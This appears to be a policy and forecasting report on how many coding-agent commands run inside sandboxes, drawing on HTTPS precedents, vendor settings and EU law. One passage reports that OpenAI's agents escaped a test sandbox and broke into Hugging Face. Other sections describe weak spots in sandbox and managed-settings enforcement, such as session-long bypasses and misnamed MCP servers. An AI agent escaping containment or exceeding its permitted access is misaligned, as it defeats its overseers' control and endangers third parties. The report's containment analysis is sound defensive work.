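Two defaults with a 50% opt-out rate put fewer commands under containment than one default with a 10% rate. Even if nobody opted out, the unsupported platforms and the fallback would limit the total to at most 72%.

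The example also assumes that people who opt out run as many commands as people who don't. If they run three times as many, the 30% of users who opt out account for 56% of the commands, and the total with both sandboxes on by default drops from 50.4% to 31.5%. For real products, the third share should therefore be the share of commands run by users with the sandbox on.

### An estimate for December 2026

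Each product's share of commands is the hardest input to estimate. Bogdanov's *AI Coding Agents* reports that, among more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July 2026, 39% used Claude Code, 21% GitHub Copilot, 16% Codex and 12% Cursor. JetBrains (2026), which ran the survey, adds OpenCode at 7%, Google's Antigravity at 6% and its own AI tools at about 9%. Some developers use several products, so these figures total 110%, and Claude Code accounts for about 35% of that total.

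Claude Code's share is much larger when measured by output instead of users. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 83% of the 225.8 million visible agent contributions on public GitHub to Claude Code. Its share of commands is probably lower, because Claude Code signs its work by default, whereas Codex's command-line version leaves no public mark and much of Cursor's work appears under the developer's own name. The table below assumes that Claude Code runs half of all commands.

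| Product | Share of commands | On supported platforms | From users with a sandbox on | Stay inside | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 50% | 75% | 15% | 90% | 5.1% |
| Codex | 20% | 95% | 60% | 90% | 10.3% |
| Cursor | 12% | 75% | 50% | 80% | 3.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 10% | 90% | 5% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Others | 8% | 80% | 15% | 90% | 0.9% |

The total is about 20%. Codex runs only a fifth of the commands but accounts for half of the total, because its sandbox is on by default and works on Windows.

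The platform shares are guesses. Among the agent users Prasakis surveyed, 60% used Macs, but Windows is probably more common among developers in general.

The 15% for Claude Code includes people who run it in a container or microVM as well as those who turn on the built-in sandbox. It is well below the 38% in Prasakis's survey, which probably overstates sandbox use. The 60% for Codex takes into account that some people use full access mode. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in no-prompt mode, so Codex users probably want something similar. Those who choose full access are likely to run more commands than average. Cursor said in February that a third of requests on supported platforms ran in its sandbox. The 50% figure assumes that the default mode it introduced in May has raised that share.

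If Claude Code runs 80% of commands and the other products' shares shrink in proportion, the total falls to 14%. If it runs 35%, the total rises to 23%. Errors in the other inputs could change the total as much, so a reasonable range for today is 10% to 35%.

Anthropic's choice of default affects the total more than any of these corrections. If Claude Code's sandbox were on by default and users who opted out accounted for 30% of its commands, today's total would be about 39%. If they accounted for 20%, it would be about 44%.

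### Why agents could move faster than the precedents

Four companies make the four most popular products in the JetBrains survey, whereas DEP and ASLR on Windows depended on thousands of companies. The four companies' harnesses update often, usually automatically, so a new default can reach most users within weeks. Claude Code's auto mode went from preview to default in five months, while Microsoft took six years to make DEP a default in its linker.

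All four products already have a built-in sandbox, and some of the gaps in those sandboxes may close. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example of confining an MCP server with Codex's sandbox, which normally leaves such servers out. Closing these gaps may eventually matter more than a few points of extra coverage.

Users also gain from a sandbox, because it can remove prompts. Some of Prasakis's respondents wanted a sandbox to be "nearly invisible", and the tools differ a lot in how close they come. Prasakis tested five separate sandboxes for Macs on 23 everyday capabilities, such as sharing files and keeping installed packages. Docker's tool and one built by Prasakis each passed 19 tests, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis also chose the tests, but the gap of seven suggests that the weaker tools could be improved in obvious ways.

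### Why they could move more slowly

Makers cannot predict what an agent will need next, and agents that take on longer jobs will connect to more databases, servers and private networks. This could raise the fallback rate faster than makers can add narrow exceptions.

Anthropic also still offers no sandbox for Claude Code on Windows outside WSL2, and calling a protection the default would be awkward while many users cannot run it. The security company NCC Group notes that the mix of sandbox and permission modes makes it harder to understand what an agent is allowed to do. Users who misunderstand the settings may believe they have a sandbox when they don't.

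Model-based approval probably holds back adoption more than either of these does. It lets Anthropic satisfy users who dislike prompts without the complaints that a default sandbox would bring.

Developers could also move agents' work from their laptops to the cloud. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes a Docker service that runs agents in hosted microVMs and lets developers move work there from their own machines. In May, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 over 65% of engineering teams that code with agents will treat the traditional code editor as optional, with control moving to automated platforms. However, recent public data do not show a rapid shift to the cloud. Amplifying's weekly counts of code changes from Codex's cloud service and Cursor's background agents each fell by 10% over four weeks in November.

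Moving agents' work to the cloud could raise or lower the share of laptop commands that run in a sandbox. Suppose agents run 100 commands on laptops, 30 of them in a sandbox, and 40 then move to the cloud. If 20 of those 40 were sandboxed, the sandboxed share on laptops falls to 10 out of 60, or 17%. If only 5 were, it rises to 25 out of 60, or 42%. Routine tasks that need few local tools are the easiest to move and to sandbox, so a fall seems somewhat more likely.

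The factors that speed up adoption mostly shorten the time between a maker's decision and its effect on users, and do less to prompt the decision. This suggests that adoption will grow slowly, with one or two sharp jumps. The timing of those jumps is the main uncertainty.

### Ranges for 2027 and 2029

Anthropic released Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, so it will be just over two years old at the end of 2027 and just over four at the end of 2029. At least a quarter of the earlier protections had become a default or a requirement after two years, and at least half had after four. Faster releases and competitors that already have a default sandbox are reasons for higher odds, while auto mode is a reason for lower ones. The estimated chance that Claude Code's sandbox is on by default is 35% at the end of 2027 and 55% at the end of 2029.

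| End of | Chance that Claude Code's sandbox is on by default | Contained share if it is | Contained share if it is not | Central estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 35% | 40% | 25% | 30% | 15–50% |
| 2029 | 55% | 55% | 33% | 45% | 20–75% |

Each central estimate is an average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. For 2027, it is about 30% (0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 25). The result has a one in ten chance of falling below each range and the same chance of falling above it. The actual share at the end of 2027 is more likely to be near 25% or 40% than the average suggests, because Anthropic will either have changed the default or not.

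The 40% forecast for 2027 is close to the share calculated for Claude Code turning its sandbox on by default, at today's product shares. The 55% forecast for 2029 assumes that the other large makers have followed and that most sandboxes work on Windows. If every product had its sandbox on, 95% of commands ran on supported platforms, users opted out for 30% of those, and 10% of the rest fell back to running outside the sandbox, the contained share would be 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 60%. Some makers will probably fall short of that. Reaching 75% would require opt-outs and fallback to drop by roughly half, which could happen if makers learn to grant narrow exceptions without interrupting the user.

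Without a change at Anthropic, growth would have to come from people turning sandboxes on, employers requiring them, and Copilot and smaller products. The opt-in precedents suggest this could take a long time. At the low end, the share could still be near 20% in 2029 if the heaviest users keep choosing full access mode.

### Questions that public evidence could settle

The contained share may never become public, so a forecast of it alone would be hard to score. Anyone can answer the first three questions below from the makers' documentation on the last day of the year. If a company renames or replaces a product, its successor counts.

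| Question | Yes by end of 2027 | Yes by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Does Claude Code's documentation say that a new individual user on a Mac gets the shell sandbox without turning it on? | 35% | 55% |
| Is the same true of at least three of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot's command-line version? | 45% | 65% |
| Does Claude Code have a built-in sandbox on Windows that works without WSL2? | 65% | 85% |
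| Has one of these makers published the share of its users' local commands that ran in a sandbox over at least a month, with all permission modes included? | 20% | 40% |

For the second question, only one more product needs to qualify, since Codex and Cursor already do, but either of them could withdraw its default. The third question gets the highest probability because OpenAI has shown that a Windows sandbox is feasible, and Microsoft's MXC now provides part of what one needs. OpenAI's internal snapshot and Cursor's one-third figure are both too narrow to satisfy the fourth question.

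### Other published forecasts

Gartner, a research company that advises businesses on technology, has published several forecasts about the risks and management of agents. Some are relevant to the pressure to adopt sandboxes, but none covers how many developers will use them.

In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that 25% of companies' generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. It expected 15% to have at least one major incident a year by 2029, up from 3%. Both forecasts imply that the odds of an application having that many incidents grow by about half each year. The central estimate for the contained share, which rises from 20% in 2026 to 45% in 2029, implies almost the same growth in its odds. Gartner is forecasting something different, so the similarity doesn't confirm the estimate, but it suggests that containment may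 do little more than keep pace with the risk.

*Gartner预警：2028年四分之一安全漏洞源于智能体滥用* (张, 2026) reports another Gartner prediction, that by 2028 a quarter of companies' security breaches will result from abuse of AI agents, because companies manage machines' permissions poorly. Gartner also expects frameworks for managing coding agents to come into use within one to three years. That timing is consistent with growth in containment by 2029, but a company can adopt such a framework without confining every command on its developers' laptops.

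Gartner (2025) also expects growth in a rival to sandboxes, "guardian agents", which review, monitor or block what other agents do. It forecast that they will take 10–15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. Claude Code's classifier does this kind of work, but a forecast of spending may not capture it because users get it as part of the product.

Companies may also cut back on agents. Digital Terminal's *Gartner Predicts 40% of Enterprises Will Decommission Autonomous AI Agents by 2027* attributes the predicted cuts to weaknesses that companies find only after an incident. Gartner also warns that restricting simple agents too tightly slows work and pushes staff towards unapproved tools. If employers restrict developers' agents this way, the contained share could rise in the products employers manage while developers run more commands outside them.

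### What would change these estimates

An announcement that Claude Code's sandbox will be on by default would raise the central estimate for 2027 from 30% to about 40%. The first report on how many commands came from users who then turned it off would matter almost as much. If those users accounted for more than half of commands, the 2029 estimate should fall despite the new default. If Codex made its sandbox opt-in and only 15% of its commands came from users who turned it on, today's estimate would fall by about 8 points.

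Product shares can also change quickly. In September 2025, Amplifying counted about 82,000 code changes a week from Codex and 7,700 from Claude Code. In late November 2026, it counted 286,000 from Codex and 1.9 million from Claude Code. A similar swing towards a product with a default sandbox could raise the contained share without any developer changing a setting.

A widely reported attack on developers' laptops could speed up a maker's decision to turn its sandbox on by default, as the Blaster worm did for the Windows firewall. A serious incident elsewhere may not be enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Five months later, Claude Code's sandbox is still off by default. The incident involved OpenAI's research systems, so it gave ordinary developers little reason to worry about their own files.

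Finally, agents may do more of their work through tools outside the shell sandbox, including Claude Code's mods (add-ons that run their own code inside the program). The contained share could then rise even as a larger part of agents' work went unconfined, so a forecast of safety would need a different measure.

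## What agent makers, platform owners and employers can do

HTTPS is the security protection whose spread into general use has been best measured. It encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, so an attacker on the network can't read or alter the page. Website owners once had to buy a certificate, install it and renew it by hand. In *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, Aertsen (2016) attributes the slow early adoption of HTTPS to technical complexity and poor economic incentives.

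Several organisations then tackled both problems at about the same time. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing free certificates automatically and had more than 20 million in use by January 2017. Google's search engine ranked HTTPS sites slightly higher. Browser makers reserved some features, such as finding the user's location, for secure pages. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox also started warning people against typing passwords into insecure pages.

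*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) found that most desktop browsing used HTTPS by February 2017, although half of the top websites still used plain HTTP by default. In Chrome, HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page loads in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and has barely grown since, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Mozilla's long-running count for Firefox is lower, at under 30% in 2014 and just over 80% in 2024, partly because its method misses some HTTPS pages. A newer count in *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues) puts the share in early 2025 at 90% or more.

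### How far the effects can be separated

Nobody can say how much each measure contributed to the overall rise. Felt and colleagues list the measures without estimating their effects, and Kerschbaumer and colleagues conclude only that some combination of them worked. The timing is slight evidence that the password warnings were not the only cause, since HTTPS gained more than ten percentage points on desktops in 2016, before the warnings appeared. But some site owners may have acted because they knew the warnings were coming.

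The effect of a requirement is easier to isolate. The White House ordered federal websites to use HTTPS, and 18F (2017), a US government technology team, found that the share of executive-branch sites using it rose from a clear minority to a clear majority, overtaking the private sector. Private sites could get the same free certificates and their visitors used the same browsers, so the order probably explains much of the difference.

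Only about two million people have ever turned on Firefox's HTTPS-Only mode, an opt-in setting that asks before opening an insecure page, and about a third of them turned it off again. By comparison, 140 million users contributed to a single month of Mozilla's data. A milder mode, HTTPS-First, tries HTTPS and falls back to HTTP without asking. Although Firefox used it by default only in private windows and for some pages opened from the address bar, it accounted for 30% of the page loads that Firefox switched from HTTP to HTTPS, compared with 2% for HTTPS-Only.

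Google had offered a similar warning in Chrome since 2022, also as an opt-in. In October, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the warning is now on for everyone. They explain that users often missed the older "Not Secure" label, which appeared only after the browser had made the connection.

Google first tried the new default on a small percentage of users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google kept warnings down by leaving out private sites, such as office intranets and home routers, for which certificates are hard to get. It also contacted the companies responsible for the largest numbers of insecure page loads. Many could switch without much trouble but had never got round to it.

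By then, at least 95% of Chrome's page loads already used HTTPS. Agent makers would change their defaults much earlier in adoption, when about 20% of commands are contained.

### What each change could add

The table starts from the estimate of a 20% contained share in December 2026 and makes one change at a time. The results are as rough as that estimate.

| Change | Who can make it | What it affects | New contained share |
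|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox on by default | Anthropic | Users with the sandbox on | 39% |
| Copilot's sandbox on by default | GitHub | Users with the sandbox on | 25% |
| Claude Code's no-prompt mode only inside a sandbox | Anthropic | Users with the sandbox on | 29% |
| Every sandbox works on every platform | Makers of agents and operating systems | Supported platforms | 24% |
| No command needs to run outside | Makers of agents and tools | Commands that stay inside | 23% |
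| Employers lock the sandbox for a fifth of all commands | Employers | Users with it on, and commands that stay inside | 32% |

For the two changes of default, we assume that people who opt out run 30% of the product's commands. For the no-prompt row, we assume that no-prompt sessions run a quarter of Claude Code's commands and that none of these sessions are contained today. We also assume that the employers' developers use the same mix of products and platforms as everyone else.

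The effect of each change also depends on the others. Better platform support would add only 4 points today, because most of the developers who gained a sandbox would leave it off. It would add 10 points if Claude Code's sandbox were on by default.

### Agent makers

A default sandbox brings its maker complaints and may drive customers away, while users rarely notice the harm it prevents. GitHub's recent decisions fit this pattern. It added a local sandbox to the Copilot app in September and left it off by default (GitHub, 2026). On October 22 it began turning on Copilot features that business customers had left unconfigured, unless they had chosen a different default first, according to *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* by the consultancy Convective. GitHub was willing to change settings its customers had never touched, but it did so for features that make Copilot do more, and more use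 of Copilot is good for GitHub's business.

Makers can also reduce the number of people who turn the sandbox off by offering smaller exceptions. Copilot's command-line version lets the user approve a single file edit or web request outside the sandbox, according to the release notes *npm @github/copilot 1.0.69-3*. A later version, described in *npm @github/copilot 1.0.84-0*, allows a broader exception. When a user sees a request to run something outside an employer's sandbox, they can turn the sandbox off for the rest of the session. That is nearly as broad as `setenforce 0` was on SELinux servers, but it ends with the session, so the sandbox cannot stay off for months because the user forgot about it.

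A third option is to offer full access mode only inside a sandbox, much as browsers reserved new features for secure pages. Developers could still let an agent work uninterrupted, but only within the sandbox. Anthropic already recommends isolation for unattended work, so it would be making its own advice a requirement. But developers whose projects don't yet work in a sandbox would have to go back to approval prompts or a classifier, and some would write broad standing rules instead.

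OpenAI has tried something close to this with its own staff. Its managed settings exclude full access mode, and OpenAI (2026) describes the exceptions that make this workable. Staff can run some harmless commands outside the sandbox without asking, such as viewing a proposed code change on GitHub. Codex can reach approved addresses but not the text-sharing site Pastebin, and it asks about unfamiliar ones. This is encouraging, but unlike most companies, OpenAI can ask the people who build the sandbox to fix it.

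Makers could publish usage figures too. Google has reported the HTTPS share of Chrome's page loads for more than a decade, partly to encourage other companies to encrypt. OpenAI already uses logs from its staff to see how often the network limits block a command or cause a prompt, so makers can collect the data. Publishing the figures would show which defaults last and which makers are progressing slowly, though it would not by itself contain any commands.

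The definition would need care, because an agent maker could choose between counting sessions, requests and commands, and report whichever looks best. In an example from Felt and colleagues, two people view the same search results in the same order, but HTTPS accounts for 10% of the first person's page loads and 50% of the second's, because the first opens each result in a new tab and the second uses the back button.

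### Operating system makers

Harness makers need a supported way to confine a command and everything it starts. In 2026 Microsoft came closest to providing one. Its MXC technology translates a single policy, which can cover files and network access, for example, into the controls that Windows, macOS or Linux already has. GitHub (2026) announced on October 7 that the Copilot sandbox built on MXC was ready for general use in Copilot's command-line version, the Copilot app and some VS Code sessions.

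MXC's network limits are weaker on Windows. When a policy allows only certain addresses, Copilot sends traffic through a proxy. On macOS and Linux the sandbox stops programs from bypassing the proxy, but on Windows, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, it relies on programs to follow the proxy settings. OpenAI's first Windows prototype for Codex had the same weakness.

To prepare for a stricter policy, administrators of supported Windows machines can set the sandbox to allow and record file and process access that it would normally block. Google introduced SELinux on Android in the same way. But the sandbox provides little protection in this mode.

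Apple supplies parts of a solution. Harness makers depend on its command for applying Seatbelt profiles, but Apple has long marked that command as deprecated. Apple also has Containers, which runs Linux programs in small virtual machines on a Mac but can't run programs that need macOS itself, such as Xcode.

In November, Willison released three prototypes that make such tools easier to use (*External sandboxes for coding agents*, 2026). One uses Apple's Containers, another uses Microsoft's Quicksand, and the third emulates a small Linux computer. The agent runs on the Mac as usual but sends its commands to the sandbox. All three accept commands in the same format, so a developer can use any of them with Claude Code, Codex or another agent called Pi. With Pi, setup takes two commands. These are still prototypes, but shared, free tools like them could make containment easier for agent builders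 to adopt, as Let's Encrypt did with encryption for small websites.

On Linux, no single company can supply the missing parts. Copilot's sandbox needs several networking packages, according to release information copied on git.cynarski.dev. Harnesses that use bubblewrap still have to deal with Ubuntu's limit on namespaces.

Operating system support may soon matter more because agents are starting to use smaller models. Jaloza (2026) announced in *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* that Copilot will soon determine when a model on the user's computer can handle a task. Willison warns that smaller models make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection. A sandbox applies the same restrictions to them as to stronger models.

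### Repairing what breaks

Developers report that sandboxes interfere with local servers, logins and shared files. Each problem needs its own fix, and so far agent makers have done much of this work.

Local servers show why the fixes are hard. Many test suites start a small server on the developer's machine and connect to it. From version 1.0.83, Copilot's sandbox blocked these connections on macOS and Linux, even when the sandboxed command had started the server. Users can restore them by allowing access to the local network, but this also lets the agent reach any service on the machine, perhaps including a database. A narrower exception would cover only servers started inside the sandbox.

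Logins fail in less obvious ways. In Copilot's sandbox, GitHub's command-line tool could use the wrong account when a developer had several, until version 1.0.84-0 fixed it. The same version fixed crashes on Windows when another program, such as npm, ran Git in the background.

File sharing involves a tradeoff because the shared folders where build tools keep downloaded packages and settings can also contain passwords for private package servers. GitHub lets administrators block automatic access to these folders but warns that some builds and downloads will then fail. Tool makers could remove the tradeoff by storing passwords separately from packages. Alternatively, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the password to each approved request, as in Willison's prototypes, so the agent never sees it.

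Agent makers could use their logs to find the few tools that cause most failures and contact those tools' makers directly, as Google did with the largest sources of HTTP traffic. The gain in the table is only 3 points, but that figure excludes people who turn the sandbox off because of a broken tool.

### Employers' central settings

Employers can require a sandbox for many developers at once. GitHub built most of the controls for this in 2026. In June it let administrators switch off Copilot's no-prompt mode (GitHub, *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026). In July it released a central settings file that Copilot downloads when a user signs in and checks again every hour (GitHub, *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available*, 2026). Administrators can now use this file to require the sandbox.

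In this file, requiring a sandbox takes three settings. The first, `enabled`, turns the sandbox on and prevents developers from turning it off in their own settings. But a developer whose tests fail can still turn it off for that session through the approval prompt, unless `allowBypass` is set to false. The third setting, `failIfUnavailable`, stops Copilot from working if it can't enforce the sandbox. An employer who uses only `enabled` may still have many unconfined sessions.

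A mistake in the file can also remove the protection. On September 25, GitHub released a validator for the JSON file because malformed JSON and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced", as quoted in Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*. A single missing comma makes JSON malformed. Developers are unlikely to report the problem, because an agent without its limits works as usual and may even fail less often.

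Copilot's command-line version handles some configuration errors safely. If the setting that disables no-prompt mode has a value it doesn't recognise, it blocks the mode anyway. But restrictions can fail to apply even when the settings file is valid. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that a locally distributed file places no restrictions on a machine that never receives it. A developer with Copilot licences from two organisations may miss the employer's settings because they selected the wrong organisation for billing. Some employers also let teams replace the sandbox policy. A team's version replaces the whole policy, so a team that copies `enabled` but leaves out `allowBypass` brings back the session-long exception.

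In July, GitHub reduced some of these risks by letting employers install the settings on each device, where they apply however the developer signs in (GitHub, 2026). Convective, which sells help with this kind of work, recommends testing the limits after every policy change with a script that has the agent try to read a forbidden folder, contact a blocked address and use a forbidden credential. A validator can't replace this test, because it checks the file and not the developer's machine.

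Each product has its own settings, so a company that locks Copilot also has to manage Claude Code, Codex and anything else its developers install. No public count exists of employers who require a sandbox, and the 32% in the table only illustrates what could happen if many did.

### Insurers and extension marketplaces

An insurer could charge less for cover if a company confines its agents, or refuse to pay for harm by an unconfined one. Searches up to early December 2026 found no published insurance terms of either kind. An insurer with such terms would need better evidence of confinement than a settings file, since the settings may not be in force.

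We also found no extension marketplace whose terms require MCP servers or other add-ons to run in a sandbox. Apple's sandboxing rule for the Mac App Store suggests that such terms could work for add-ons that people get mainly from one place, but developers can usually install an MCP server from anywhere.

Employers can impose similar conditions. Copilot's central settings can limit add-ons to approved marketplaces and require local MCP servers to run in the sandbox. In November GitHub also let employers require that extensions and MCP servers come through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. Employers can approve an MCP server by name, but users choose the names, so a developer could give an unapproved server an approved name. GitHub advises employers to check the server's address or exact start command instead.

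### The case against hard defaults

A sandbox that is on by default will slow some developers down, especially if they can't turn it off. In Google's test, the median user saw Chrome's warning less than once a week. At the rates in OpenAI's snapshot, a developer who ran two sessions of 300 commands each working day would see about one prompt a week if a model reviewed requests first, and more than 40 a day if it didn't. So by Google's standard, a default sandbox seems tolerable if a model handles most exceptions, but premature if the user has to.

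Developers can also switch to a less restricted agent, which is easy because many already use more than one. In the table's estimate, turning the sandbox on by default raises Claude Code's contribution to the contained share of commands from about 5 percentage points to 24. Nearly four-fifths of Claude Code's commands would have to move to unconfined agents to erase that gain, and the first people to leave would probably be those who would have turned the sandbox off anyway. Switching is therefore a weak objection to the default if the aim is to contain more commands overall. It is a much stronger objection from Anthropic's position, because losing even a few percent of its users to a competitor would hurt.

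The risk of false confidence is harder to judge. A developer who knows the sandbox is on may give the agent more freedom than the sandbox makes safe. In Wu and colleagues' survey, many developers said limits on agents would persuade them to allow more autonomy. If the limits are weak, the risk from that extra autonomy could outweigh the protection, but nobody has measured whether this happens.

A maker could reduce the disruption by applying a strict default only to new projects. Kerschbaumer and colleagues suggest a similar approach for browsers, which would block new sites without HTTPS but still open old ones, though they see no easy way to find out how old a website is. New projects are easier to identify, because a harness can record when a developer first opens each one. Existing projects would keep their settings, and new ones would start in the sandbox before anyone had built habits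 or scripts that depend on full access. The contained share would rise more slowly than under a default for all projects, but fewer developers would have a reason to turn the sandbox off on the first day.

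## What governments, courts and standards bodies can do

None of the main laws and public programmes on software security explicitly requires a coding agent to run its commands in a sandbox. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest. From December 2027, it will require products to be secure by default, but it leaves makers to work out what that means for an agent.

| Measure | Who it binds | Date | Does it reach coding agents? |
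|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Commercial suppliers of hardware and software in the EU | Main duties from 11 December 2027 | Yes, most of them |
| British rules on connected products | Makers, importers and sellers of consumer devices | 29 April 2024 | No |
| US federal orders on DNSSEC, HTTPS and email | Federal agencies | 2008, 2015 and 2017 | No |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Products released after 9 December 2026 | Yes, but it leaves out data used for work |
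| California's suit against OpenAI | OpenAI, if the state wins | Filed 16 November 2026 | Not directly |
| CISA's Secure by Design pledge | Nobody, legally | May 2024 | Only if the maker signs |
| NIST's work on agent standards | Nobody | February 2026 | Yes |
| Joint guidance on agentic AI | Nobody | 1 May 2026 | Yes |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers almost any product that contains software, as well as software sold by itself. It requires products to have a "secure by default configuration" and to "reduce the impact of an incident using appropriate exploitation mitigation mechanisms and techniques". Both duties hold "where applicable", based on the maker's own risk assessment. A maker can agree to a less secure default with a business customer, but only for a tailor-made product.

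A regulator could argue that an agent with no sandbox fails both duties. In Anthropic's case, the regulator could quote the company's engineers, who say the classifier is no substitute for a sandbox. The act also requires products to protect data and programs against changes the user has not authorised, and an agent that follows a planted instruction may make such a change.

Anthropic could reply that the act requires only "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", that a classifier provides this, and that a default sandbox would break legitimate work. Both readings fit the text, so the act makes a default sandbox more likely without clearly requiring one.

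Makers of most products will assess their own compliance with the act. They must record how each requirement applies and keep the file available to national authorities for at least ten years. The act sets stricter checks for some listed products, including browsers, password managers and operating systems. The list also includes hypervisors, which run virtual machines, and some container software, but it doesn't name coding agents. A product that isolates agents may therefore face stricter checks than the agents inside it.

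### Agents that cost nothing

The act applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, but these include free programs through which the maker earns money from other services. The act would almost certainly cover a harness that is free to download but needs a paid subscription to a model, even if the harness's source code is public.

*What the EU CRA actually asks of your engineering team*, by Kilo, which makes a coding agent, says firms that ship an installer or a command-line tool are probably manufacturers under the act. It adds that if a desktop program is useless without the company's online service, that service is part of the product. On this reading, the act also covers the hosted model behind a harness. Agents that people use only through a browser may fall outside it, because the advisory firm Thomas Murray reports that the Commission's guidance excludes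 most such web apps.

The act does not cover open source software whose maker earns no money from it, even if other companies build it into their products. The volunteers who maintain bubblewrap, for example, would have no duties as manufacturers, but a company that sells a harness built on bubblewrap would be responsible for the harness.

The act creates a category called "stewards" for organisations, such as foundations, that support open source projects meant for commercial use. Stewards have lighter duties, which include having a documented cybersecurity policy, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. Authorities cannot fine them for breaking the act.

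### Dates, fines and standards

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, including for products already on sale. From 11 December 2027, products must also be secure by default. Products released before that date are exempt unless the maker substantially modifies them afterwards, but coding agents gain features so often that few would stay exempt for long.

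A maker that breaks the main requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €250 million.

The main duties start only three weeks before the end of 2027, so they matter more for the 2029 forecast. If both makers turned on the sandboxes in Claude Code and Copilot by default everywhere, today's contained share would rise by about 24 percentage points. If they did so only in the EU, and developers there ran a quarter of all agent commands, it would rise by about 6 points.

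Technical standards will probably determine much of what "secure by default" means in practice. The first one was published on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The first standard sets general principles for many kinds of product, and later ones will cover specific kinds. The Commission's examples include operating systems, browsers and password managers, but not coding agents.

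In July, the European Commission also published non-binding guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, with 67 practical examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a ruling on an agent's default settings could be years away.

### Britain's narrower default

British law already requires a much narrower default of this kind. Since 29 April 2024, every consumer device that connects to the internet or a network must have a password that is unique to that device or chosen by the user. Makers also have to publish a way to report security flaws and say how long they will provide security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

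The rules cover products such as routers, cameras and televisions. They exclude ordinary laptops and desktop computers, and they don't apply to an agent that someone installs later.

The password rule is easy to enforce because an inspector can buy two routers and compare their passwords. But public data on compliance are limited and mostly cover how makers receive reports of flaws, so they can't show how many products changed their passwords because of the law. Changing a password scheme breaks very little, whereas a default sandbox can stop a developer's tests from running. So even full compliance in Britain would be weak evidence that a sandbox rule would go as smoothly.

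### Do government rules spread?

The Cyber Resilience Act bars EU countries from adding their own cybersecurity conditions for selling the products it covers. But it lets public and private bodies set stricter conditions for the products they buy or use. For example, a German ministry could refuse to use agents without a locked sandbox.

Such a rule would have a larger effect if it also changed what other customers get. Three US federal orders give some evidence on whether that happens, since each required agencies to adopt a security standard that was optional for everyone else.

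The first, in August 2008, concerned DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the system that looks up internet addresses, so that attackers can't forge the answers. Agencies had until December 2009 to sign their domains. Many missed the deadline, but agencies eventually signed most of their domains. The standard spread much less outside government. *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem* (Chung et al., 2017) found it on only about 1% of .com domains. The share was around half in the Netherlands and Sweden, where the national registries gave discounts for signed domains.

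18F found that the order on HTTPS moved federal websites ahead of private ones. Private sites later caught up, but free certificates and browser warnings were also pushing them to adopt HTTPS, so their progress is weak evidence that the order had an effect beyond federal sites.

The third order, in October 2017, dealt with forged email. A standard called DMARC lets the owner of a domain publish a policy for messages that fail an authenticity check: reject them, treat them as suspicious, or deliver them and send the owner a report. The order gave federal agencies 90 days to publish any policy and a year to choose rejection. At the one-year deadline, about three quarters of their domains had a policy of rejecting forged messages, according to the email security company Agari. Most large companies at the time either had no policy or had one that blocked nothing.

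Email providers applied broader pressure. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring a DMARC policy from anyone who sends their users large amounts of email. Companies that had ignored the federal example now had a reason to adopt one, because their messages might otherwise not arrive.

In all three cases, government moved well ahead of the private sector, but there is little sign that this prompted companies to follow. These cases are an imperfect test of purchasing rules, because agencies mostly had to change settings on their own domains. By contrast, if a government refused to buy agents without a certain feature, the maker might build the feature and offer it to all customers.

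For AI agents, though, most of the features a government would ask for already exist, such as the central settings in Copilot that let an employer lock the sandbox. A maker could meet a federal rule by giving agencies those settings, without changing the default for other customers. If federal agencies ran 2% of all agent commands and locked their sandboxes, the share of commands that are contained would rise by only about 1 percentage point. A purchasing rule would be more useful if it covered features that are still missing, such as confinement for MCP servers in Claude Code and Codex.

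### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. It treats software as a product and applies to products released after 9 December 2026. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, it does not cover open source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. If the product breaks a mandatory requirement meant to prevent the harm in question, the court must presume a defect, although the maker can try to rebut that presumption. From December 2027, a breach of the duty to be secure by default could therefore help someone whose files an agent destroyed.

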